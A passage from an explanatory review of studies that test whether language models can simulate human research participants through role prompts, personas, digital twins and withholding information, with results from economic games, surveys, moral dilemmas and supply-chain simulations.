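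Only further training produced a match. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the 108 human choices, with reasons reconstructed from the original paper. The divergence fell to 0.015, and the difference was no longer significant in a permutation test (p = 0.34). This result measures how well the model reproduces its training data. Lee, a co-author, reports in a 2026 presentation, *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?*, that the same model fails on a simple variation of the game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from many psychology experiments, still had a divergence of 0.20 on the original game.

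Gao and colleagues chose this game partly because the models were unlikely to have memorised it. To check, they asked each model 100 times to state the rules, and nearly every attempt failed. The models stated the rules correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time for the beauty contest, a better-known test of level-k reasoning in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Human-like play in famous games may therefore partly reflect memory of published results. The check is not conclusive because, as Lee points out, a model can have memorised material that it does not reproduce on request.

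### A student in a potion game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller role instruction on newer models. They used a game in which players brew potions by putting ingredients in the right order. Players have to find the recipes for six potions by trial and error, and some recipes need two ingredients while others need four. After some practice, players have 144 attempts and choose which potion to try before each one. They then take a surprise test on all six. For comparison with humans, 175 people played the game, with no extra reward for learning the recipes. Each model played 50 times.

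The role instruction described the player as a university student who was earning course credit in a psychology study, did not know what the study was about, and wanted to do their best and answer honestly, as a typical participant would. The instruction was longer than "you are a human" but gave no biographical detail beyond the player being a student.

| Average | People | GPT-5, no role | GPT-5, student | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no role | Gemini 2.5 Pro, student |
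|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes while learning | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Correct recipes in the test | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Chose the same potion again | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Cycles through all six potions | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 | 10.28 |
| Systematic tests of recipes | 13.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 3.62 | 1.38 |

Without a role, GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept making that potion, which gave it a high score while learning and a low one in the test. Qwen3 32B behaved in much the same way. The student role hardly changed either model's behavior.

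The role instruction did change Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour. Before the instruction, it repeated potions and went through all six in a fixed order about as often as people did, with no significant difference in the median or distribution of either measure. When told to answer as a student, it repeated potions much less than people and cycled through them about five times as often. The instruction removed one difference from people, in the list position of the favourite potion, but worsened two of the closest matches.

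Asking Gemini to reason step by step had a similar effect, raising the number of cycles to 4.38. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped it find the recipes sooner, leaving more time to rehearse them. The student role may have worked the same way, perhaps because it included wanting to do one's best. If so, Gemini responded to the instruction about effort at least as much as to the one about being a typical student.

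People played on a screen and the models played in text, which could explain some of the gap. Molinaro and colleagues had a later model, GPT-5.4, play on the same kind of web page as the human participants, without the student role. It still differed significantly from people on every measure except the position of its favourite potion. So the interface does not explain the whole gap, though nobody has shown how the role instruction would affect GPT-5.4.

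### A prompt tuned until it looked human

A researcher can describe human behaviour to the model instead of naming a role and leaving the model to work out how a human behaves. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, did this in two preregistered experiments, whose research questions they had published in advance. Two partners see the same ten abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One describes a figure and the other picks it out. They swap roles over 50 rounds, and each figure comes up five times. Human pairs soon settle on a short description for each figure.

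In the first experiment, GPT-5 received the same instructions as the human participants, plus notes on how to format its replies. Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 percent accuracy while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56 to 99 percent, but their descriptions only shrank from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs did worst, improving from 54 percent to only about 70 percent, with descriptions still around 30 words long at the end. People mostly compared the figures to things, while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes.

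For the second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a "Humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They ran games between copies of GPT-5 and adjusted the prompt until the descriptions resembled human ones and shrank at a similar rate. New participants then played 39 games with GPT-5 using the Humanlike prompt, 39 with GPT-5 using the original prompt and 32 with each other.

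| Measure | Humanlike prompt compared with original prompt | Humanlike prompt compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of descriptions | Much shorter | No significant difference |
| Accuracy | Slightly better (p = 0.04) | Clearly worse |
| Reuse of earlier words | No significant difference | Worse |
| Partner's ratings | Better | Worse |
| Partner thought it was human | 59 percent, up from 12 | 59 percent, compared with 84 for real people |

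The match in length is weak evidence of human-likeness because Jones and colleagues had tuned the prompt to produce it. Accuracy and the reuse of words are better tests because they depend on how the partners interact, and the mixed pairs still fell short on both. Some of the improvement went beyond style. With the original prompt, GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked with a human partner than one that had failed. With the Humanlike prompt, descriptions in the mixed pairs stayed closer to the previous one when it had succeeded than when it had failed.

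The 59 percent is no better or worse than guessing, so the partners could not reliably tell that they were playing with a model, even though the games went less well than games between people. A researcher who judged the prompt by whether its output seemed human would have overrated it.

### Roles that moved answers more

The clearest effects of a role come from older models. In *The Role of Roles*, Guler, Cahalane and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three workplace decisions taken from earlier studies of people. Each model answered either in a human role, such as a student or a manager, or as an AI system that supports decisions. The researchers collected 880 responses in October and November 2023.

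In the first task, the model rated how likely eight emails were to be phishing, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.89 in the student role and 8.76 in the AI role. Ratings varied much more in the student role, with a standard deviation of 1.95 compared with 0.59. In the earlier study, people were more likely to fall for emails closely related to their lives. The model rated such emails about 1.8 points lower than the others in the student role and about 1.0 point lower in the AI role.

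The second task was whether to launch software with known defects. The prompt asked the model to take the perspective of either a shareholder or a user whom the defects might harm. Switching perspectives changed the model's reported guilt by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when it played a human manager, and by 1.0 when it played an AI system. In the third task, on whether to continue a risky IT project, describing the decision-maker as having more control also had a larger effect in the human role.

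These are large differences for such a small change. In the software task, the human version began "You work for eComSoft", and the AI version described the model as an LLM used by that company. But Guler and colleagues had no condition without a role, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the human role making answers more emotional and how much from the AI role making them less so. They also compared the direction of the effects with earlier findings, but not the distributions of answers. A model can show the same biases as people, but far too strongly or too weakly.

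### Why the results differ

The studies made different comparisons, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Comparing a "human" role with an "AI" role shifts the model's answers in two directions, whereas Gao and colleagues and Molinaro and colleagues compared a human role with no role. If an instruction-tuned model already answers somewhat like a person by default, there is less for the human role to change.

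How much a role instruction helps also depends on the task. The word "student" or "manager" is a good clue to how someone might rate an email or how guilty they might feel, and training text contains many examples of people expressing such reactions. It is a much weaker clue to which number to request in the 11–20 game or when to move on to another potion, because human answers in those tasks come from limited reasoning and gradual learning, which the role instruction doesn't describe.

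Models can also respond differently to the same wording, as GPT-5 and Gemini did, and training can instil tendencies that prompts do not remove. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied the size, temperature, training and prompt wording of Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared fund. Instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round than base models did. People's contributions fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but did not reproduce the mix of shallow and deep reasoners found among people.

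More capable models may need more guidance on how deeply people reason. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, has Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller models play the 11–20 game against opponents of a set depth, from level 0 to level 9. The correct play is always one level deeper than the opponent's, so the experiment measures whether a model can reason to the required depth. It does not include an instruction to play as a human. A model that could reason to any depth would still need information about where people tend to stop, which the instruction "you are a human" does not provide.

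Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, put that missing information into the prompt. They gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of reasoning and chose the mixture that best fitted Arad and Rubinstein's data. On four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the same mixture's prediction error was 53 to 73 percent lower than that of GPT-4o without such instructions. In a test on 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320, it gave on average 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made.

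A prompt can also appear to work because of how the researcher chose it. Manning and Horton argue that someone who tries enough prompts can nearly always find one that fits a single set of human answers. In their invented example, people offer between $6 and $9 in a $20 dictator game. A prompt telling the model to offer a random amount in that range would match them perfectly but make no sense in a game with $5. Only a different game would expose the problem, because the prompt would also fit any answers held back from the same people. Manning and Horton also tried prompts unrelated to the reasoning behind the 11–20 game, such as historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types. Some of these prompts matched people's answers in one version of the game but failed in others.

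## Giving the role a biography, preferences or values

A persona adds facts about a person to a role instruction. When every simulated participant receives the prompt "you are a human player", their answers can differ only by chance. Personas give each participant a different prompt, so their answers can differ for some of the same reasons people's do, such as age, income or a dislike of unequal shares.

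### How researchers build personas

The shortest personas list a few demographic facts, like the profiles that failed to make models play the 11–20 game more like humans. Others give scores on traits such as patience or altruism. The longest, used for digital twins, contain one person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions.

Some researchers have a model invent the details. This is riskier, because the model's assumptions about people affect both the persona and its answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a finding that bias grows as a persona includes more model-written material. The personas in the experiments below all use real people's data.

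A researcher with a long record also has to decide whether the prompt should contain every question and answer, a summary, a life story, or only the past answers that seem relevant to the new question. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy in one earlier study, but in another a summary of survey answers did worse than the full record. The paper tests a fixed format with three parts: the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a program that learns which parts of a record matter for each kind of task and writes explicit rules for when and in which direction those parts should change the prediction.

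To simulate a population, researchers use a set of personas with the same mix of characteristics. If persona k represents a share wₖ of the population, the predicted share of people choosing option a is

q(a) = Σₖ wₖ · q(a | persona k).

If there is one persona for each person in a representative sample of N people, each persona has a weight of 1/N. The combined answers vary partly because the personas differ and partly because each persona's answers vary by chance.

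The main argument for personas is that they add differences between simulated people, but the main objection is that models turn a person's characteristics into stereotypes. A good match to the population's overall distribution of answers can hide this. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a five-point scale, and everyone chooses either 2 or 4. In the first group 60 percent choose 4, and in the second 40 percent do. A model that gives every persona its group's most common answer will say 4 for the whole first group and 2 for the whole second group. Half of its answers are then 4 and half are 2, as among the real people. But the group averages are 2 points apart instead of 0.4, and 40 percent of the individual answers are wrong.

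### The digital-twin study

The largest test of personas is the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, which comprises 19 smaller studies with 164 outcomes. The team preregistered the outcomes and the main performance measures, but made no predictions about how well the twins would do. The 1,784 participants had already spent almost two and a half hours, on average, answering 500 questions for a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. More than half of the questions concerned personality, and the rest covered cognitive ability, economic preferences, known biases, prices and demographics.

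Between April and June 2025, the participants answered new questions about topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. The researchers then gave the same questions to GPT-4.1, with each person's 500 earlier answers in the prompt. For comparison, they ran the model with either only the 14 demographic answers or an empty persona.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
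|---|---|---|
| Full record (500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only (14 answers) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The other 486 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). A summary a tenth as long as the full record, with percentile ranks in place of the individual personality answers, performed about as well. The correlation for the empty persona is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.

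The full record did help the model rank people. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while full personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full personas put the two people in the right order. In the study that asked about this feeling, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

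Such a large improvement was unusual. The average correlation was 0.197, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 percent (0.197 squared) of the variation between people. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero.

Five hundred answers about someone's personality and abilities apparently contain limited information about how that person will answer an unrelated question, so the language model may not be the main problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning program on some participants' answers to each new question and had it predict everyone else's. Even with the full records and 650 people to train on, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which hadn't seen anyone's answers to the new question, matched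 the correlation of a program trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on only about 75.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic differences between the twins' answers and people's. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too similar to one another. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its human counterpart's, but by only 0.175 from the answer the model gave with an empty persona.

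The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins were closer still to the personas with only demographics, at an average distance of 0.132, and the researchers conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both kinds of persona ran on the same model and shared the same 14 facts, so their answers would be similar in any case. The distance also doesn't show whether the twins exaggerated differences between groups, as the model in the five-point example did. A direct test would compare, for example, the gap between Democratic and Republican twins with the gap between real Democrats and Republicans. The machine-learning program also gained little accuracy from the full record, so the twins may resemble the demographic personas partly because the extra answers added little useful information.

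Representation bias means that the twins were more accurate for some groups than for others, in this case people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The lack of individuation may partly explain this, since a model that stays close to one typical answer will be further off for people with unusual views.

The twins also had ideological biases. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. But they rated creative ideas lower when told that a human had produced them.

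The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, even though their prompts included the person's results on dozens of cognitive test questions. They also did not show two biases in which adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two. They favoured the default option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, which suggests they had learned the classic result from published research.

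### What would you pay?

*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested personas on spending decisions. An earlier study had collected 65 facts about each of 522 Koreans in their thirties, including education, family background and knowledge of the arts. The participants imagined being able to attend a concert and an art exhibition. For each, they said whether they would go at the regular price, whether they would go if they could choose the price, and how much they would then pay. Those who would not go even at a price they chose gave a reason.

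GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B received each person's 65 facts and the same questions and pictures, in Korean. All three models ran at a temperature of zero. In one condition, the model's own earlier answers stayed in the conversation. In the other, the researchers replaced them with the person's real answers before asking the next question.

| Percentage of people predicted exactly | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen |
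|---|---|---|---|
| Concert price, model's own earlier answers | 5.4 | 22.3 | 9.8 |
| Concert price, person's real earlier answers | 15.7 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| Exhibition price, model's own earlier answers | 16.2 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Exhibition price, person's real earlier answers | 28.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| Everything right, model's own earlier answers | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everything right, person's real earlier answers | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

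Naming an exact price is a hard test because a guess that is slightly off counts as a miss. The yes-or-no questions are easier, but the models did not do much better on them than they would have by always answering yes. The paper's percentages imply that 409 of the 522 people, or 78 percent, would go to the concert at a price they chose, so always answering yes would be right that often. With the person's real earlier answers, GPT-4o was right 71 percent of the time, Qwen 77 percent and Llama 81 percent. For the exhibition, always answering yes would be right 63 percent of the time. The models were right 63 to 68 percent of the time using their own earlier answers, and 66 to 76 percent using the person's.

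Choi and colleagues found the models more convincing at the group level. They fitted the same statistical model to the human and the simulated answers to see which personal characteristics predicted willingness to attend and the price offered. When the conversation included the person's real earlier answers, between 72 and 86 percent of the characteristics had an effect in the same direction in both. When the models generated those earlier answers themselves, only 55 to 66 percent did, and chance would give about 50. Much of the agreement therefore depended on having real answers from the people being simulated, which a researcher who wants to replace participants won't have. The simulated prices also bunched at a few values, and including the real answers made the predictions more accurate but the bunching worse.

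GPT-4o got everything right for about 21 people when it received the 65 facts as a list, but for only one person when the facts were rewritten as a life story. The other two models also did worse with the story. However, all of these counts are small, and the two formats did about equally well on many single questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that a story distracts the model from the facts that matter for the decision.

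More elaborate prompting did not help consistently either. The share of people for whom GPT-4o got everything right fell from 4.0 percent to 2.5 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 3.1 percent with a retrieval step, and 1.7 percent when it was shown the answers of three similar people. With retrieval, Llama's share rose from 1.0 to 1.9 percent.

Retrieval was more useful in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, 2026), perhaps because longer records leave more to select from. Jia built personas from Dutch survey panel members' backgrounds and their answers from before 2023, then compared the personas' predictions with the same people's later answers. The personas brought the overall response distributions closer to the human ones, especially on stable attributes and values. They were still limited at predicting individuals' answers, and they did not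 reproduce how a person's answers to different questions are related. They did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on rare or varied answers, which is a problem for the case for personas because they are supposed to add variety.

### Traits in the ultimatum game

Personas worked better when the traits were closely related to the decision. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used data on 1,000 Americans whose preferences an earlier study had measured with real money at stake. The data included 21 traits, such as altruism, patience, aversion to risk, dislike of having less than someone else, and willingness to punish. Each of 1,000 simulated players received one real person's trait scores, age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test. A second version used only six of the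 traits, chosen to represent the main patterns among the 21, and a third used no persona.

The players divided 100 coins, worth 10 cents each, in a single round of the ultimatum game. The table shows the Wasserstein distance, in hundredths, between the simulated decisions and those of human players in another study.

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Making offers | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
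| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Making offers | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Making offers | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | Responding | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responding | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responding | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Without personas, the models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, while people became gradually more willing to accept as the offer rose. With personas, the models rejected more of the unfair offers, and their acceptance rates also rose gradually with the offer. The best persona reduced the distance between the models' and people's decisions as responders by more than half in all three models.

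The offers improved less. Gemini had almost always offered 40 coins, and with traits it mostly offered 50, so its offers still varied little. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that offers are harder to steer because the player has to anticipate the other person's reaction. A responder only has to react to a fixed offer, and a score for willingness to punish or dislike of having less nearly describes that reaction. Most of the 500 answers in the digital-twin study had no such direct link to the new questions.

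Gemini's responders matched people better when given six traits than when given 21. Kitadai and colleagues think Gemini may have taken the longer list too literally and so rejected too many offers, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the stereotyping objection would extend from demographic groups to traits.

The result supports the claim that personas can add useful differences between simulated people, but the traits came from people who did not play the game. The study therefore cannot show whether the simulated players who rejected an offer matched the people who would have rejected it. The temperature was also zero, so players without personas had almost nothing to make them differ. A control group with randomly scrambled traits would have shown how much of the improvement came from real combinations of traits rather than from variety of any kind.

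### Telling the model which principle to apply

A prompt can also give the model a value without describing a person. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) asked whether a legal system could make a model apply that system's ethical principles. They gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, most of them versions of the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one.

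A utilitarian would divert the trolley because that saves more lives. On the deontological view in the study, human dignity is absolute, so nobody may weigh one life against others. The researchers told the models to follow one of these principles, told them to balance the two, or gave them no such instruction. Their human benchmark came from earlier experiments and from a website that presents trolley problems as a game, so it is not a representative sample. On average across the dilemmas, 52 percent of these people chose to sacrifice the smaller group.

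| Instruction | GPT-4 sacrificed the few | o3-mini sacrificed the few | GPT-3.5 refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 24% |
| Treat dignity as absolute | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Balance dignity against lives saved | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% | 5% |

The reasoning model o3-mini followed the instruction to treat dignity as absolute, while GPT-4 mostly ignored it. In the standard trolley problem, GPT-4 diverted the trolley every time, whatever the instruction. It chose just as often to have a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. The instruction did change its choices in the footbridge problem, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. GPT-4 never pushed him when told to treat dignity as absolute, but did so in 80 percent of runs when told to save as many lives as possible.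 GPT-3.5 responded to the dignity instruction mainly by refusing to choose.

When o3-mini obeyed the instruction, its rate fell from 76 to 13 percent, further from the human rate of 52 percent. GPT-4's choices were closest to people's under the same instruction, partly because GPT-4 followed the instruction only in some dilemmas. People typically accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, so they don't apply either principle consistently. A model that applies one principle consistently therefore exaggerates how a person who holds it behaves.

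Engel and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini ignored the instruction to balance the two principles. This conclusion is harder to judge, because the instruction told the model to consider the number of lives saved but didn't specify how much weight to give it. With this instruction, o3-mini diverted the trolley in 96 percent of runs and took the patient's organs in 24 percent, which could be interpreted as balancing. But without any instruction, it took the organs about as often, in 28 percent of runs.

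When Engel and colleagues asked the models to predict human choices, the models underestimated how often people decide on deontological grounds. The models' own choices were even more utilitarian than these predictions.

The journal version of the study, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2026, adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract (reprinted in the economist Alvin Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the ethical instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias that the instructions did little to change.

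## Leaving out information that human participants lacked

Besides adding a persona to the prompt, researchers can limit the model to the information a human participant had. They can leave a fact out of the prompt, include it with a note that the simulated person does not know it, tell the model to ignore something it learned in training, or remove the fact from the model. The last option might mean using a model trained only on text written before a certain event.

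If human participants lacked a fact, leaving it out of the prompt is the easiest and most secure way to keep it from affecting the model's answers. A fact left in the prompt can affect them even with a note that participants didn't know it. But omission works only for facts specific to one experiment, such as the cards someone happened to draw, because the model may already have learned general knowledge and famous results in training.

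### The same gamble, described and experienced

Suppose one option gives 32 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while the other always gives 3. A model that knows the odds can calculate that the gamble has an expected value of 3.2 points and choose it over the certain 3.

A person who doesn't know the odds has to try the options. If they draw ten times from each, the chance that they never see the 32 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Someone who has seen only zeros from the gamble will sensibly take the sure 3. One 32 in ten draws brings the gamble's average to 3.2, and two or more bring it to at least 6.4. So if everyone picked the option with the higher average so far, about 35 percent would take the sure 3 and 65 percent would gamble.

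A model that is given only the draws has the same evidence as the person. Each simulated participant needs its own draws, ideally those of a real participant. The number of draws also has to match the human's. With 20 draws, a single 32 gives an average of 1.6, and the same rule leads to the sure option 39 percent of the time.

People do more than compare averages when they make decisions. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, such as those based on a weather forecast, from decisions from experience, such as whether to cross a busy street. People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its probability, but often act as if it matters less when they have learned about it from experience. Unlucky samples explain part of the difference, and people may also rely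 too much on recent outcomes.

### Histories in place of odds

Ge and colleagues tested whether language models also choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of stated odds. They used seven widely used models from large developers and 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models and 360 Americans chose between three pairs of options, framed as gains and as losses. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for certain. Some questions stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from them. The prompts did not ask the models to play a person, so the experiment tested the effect of withholding information without role-play.

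The researchers call the difference between the two kinds of question the description-history gap. The models read about past outcomes and did not produce them through their own choices, so "experience" would be the wrong word.

Across all the questions, the seven widely used models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected-value maximisation. For the conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group's choices were close to people's, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

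Replacing the odds with histories of past payoffs made all seven models more like people and less like expected-value maximisers. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models, which were more human-like with 20 past payoffs than with 100. Most open-weight reasoning models also shifted a lot, so the paper's general conclusion that reasoning models behave similarly with odds or histories fits the larger developers' models best.

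Reasoning models probably react so little to the missing information because they can work out most of it from the list of payoffs. A model that counts the payoffs can estimate the odds and calculate an expected value as before.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory to the choices. It gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])),

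where u is the subjective value of an option and β is decisiveness. When β is near zero, choices split evenly between the options. At 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, the option with the higher subjective value nearly always wins. The table shows the estimates of β.

| | Gains, stated odds | Losses, stated odds | Gains, histories | Losses, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |
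| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.6 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |

With histories, the conversational models became roughly as indecisive as people, while the reasoning models remained far more decisive. People were equally decisive about gains and losses, but none of the conversational models were. The human estimates for stated odds are very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 379 for gains. They also describe the whole group, so a value near zero means people divided about evenly, which could happen even if each person had a firm preference.

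People's choices also moved closer to expected value when they saw histories. Ge and colleagues think this is why the reasoning models looked more human in that condition. Withholding information can therefore improve a match because people's choices move closer to the model's. The experiment used only three pairs of options, and these probably emphasised people's departures from expected value.

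### What each player can see

In games with several players, each player often lacks information that the others have. In the beer game, a standard exercise in supply-chain management, four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each round, they decide how much to order or produce, and the goods take two or three rounds to arrive. Spare stock costs 0.5 per unit per round, and unfilled orders cost 1. Players normally see only their own stock and the orders that reach them. Small changes in customer demand then turn into large swings in orders further up the chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

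In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four parts for 20 rounds and repeated each set-up 32 times. Each model saw only its own stage of the chain in one condition, and also saw the stock and unfilled orders at every stage in the other. As a human benchmark, the researchers used existing data from a replication project, published in 2023, in which people at two American universities played the game. The table shows the median variance of orders for teams made up of four copies of the same model.

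| Players | Own stage only | All stages visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | −41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | −23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | −10% |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | −14% |
| People, Texas | 20.5 | 17.6 | −14% |
| People, Wisconsin | 30.9 | 19.8 | −36% |

Judged by the median, the models' treatment effect was in the right direction and about the right size, but their orders had far too little spread. A few people placed enormous orders, and without shared information the mean variance at the Texas site was 8,434, while no model's was above 60. Sharing had a significant effect in a rank-based test for all four models but at only one of the two human sites. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' steadiness makes effects easier to detect. In a simulation of people, however, it also makes the benefit of sharing look more reliable than it was for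 the human participants.

The models also made a human mistake by giving too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. They did this whether or not they could see the other stages. When the players did not share information, replacing one of the three players above the shop with a reasoning model made orders vary more than in a team with no reasoning models, so better reasoning did not make up for the missing information.

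In the simulation, the models that could see every stage also received an instruction to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others had to rely only on local information. Jiang and colleagues describe access to information as the only thing they varied in the prompts, but some of the improvement may come from the suggestion to think about the whole chain.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found a similar pattern across nine experiments from the same replication project. Conversational models received the same tasks and instructions as the human participants. Several of the experiments depended on what participants knew, such as whether auction bidders learned how much they could have saved or only what they had missed by losing. The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the human effects, but the distribution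 of their responses frequently differed from people's, partly because the spread was wrong.

### One writer or separate players

In many early simulations of conversation, one model wrote every character's lines and had access to all their private information. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared such scripts with conversations between two agents that were each given only their own character's private information. The models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, are now obsolete, but the comparison shows what can go wrong when a simulation doesn't control which information each character has.

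In a bargaining task, buyers and sellers reached a deal in 94 percent of the scripts written by one model but only 30 percent of the conversations between separate agents. In another task, two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common. On average, the friend's name first came up 13 percent of the way through the scripts and 39 percent of the way through the separate agents' conversations. The model writing the script had both lists of friends, so its characters could name the shared friend almost immediately.

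Zhou and colleagues also tried separate agents that could see each other's goals and secrets. In the friend task, these agents did about as well as the scripts. In bargaining they did significantly worse, so knowing what the other side wanted does not fully explain the deals in the scripts. Having a single model write both parts apparently made the characters more agreeable.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on scripts and had it play the characters separately. It reached a deal 93 percent of the time but hardly improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to be agreeable and to guess names early, but guessing early only works for a writer who already knows the answer.

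Human judges found the scripts more natural than the conversations between separate agents, which were wordy and repetitive. A simulation can therefore seem more human because its characters have information that real people would lack. But the study did not measure how often real people reach a deal in the same situations, so the 30 percent deal rate is not necessarily closer to human behaviour than the 94 percent rate.

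### What the model fills in

The main objection to omitting information is that a model may fill the gaps with guesses that may change with the treatment. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this in their pricing experiment. Experimenters usually hide the design of a study, so participants don't know that others saw a different price. Gui and Toubia also hid it from GPT-4o-mini, using 40 supermarket products at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price.

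They first asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left out. A higher current price raised the model's figures for a competing product's price, what the customer had paid last time, and how many days remained before the product expired. In an experiment with real customers, changing the current price cannot change what they paid last time. But the model has to make up a simulated customer's past, and it uses the current price as a clue.

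Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, and compared its answers with those of about 1,000 people. People became less likely to buy as the price rose. In the model's answers, purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

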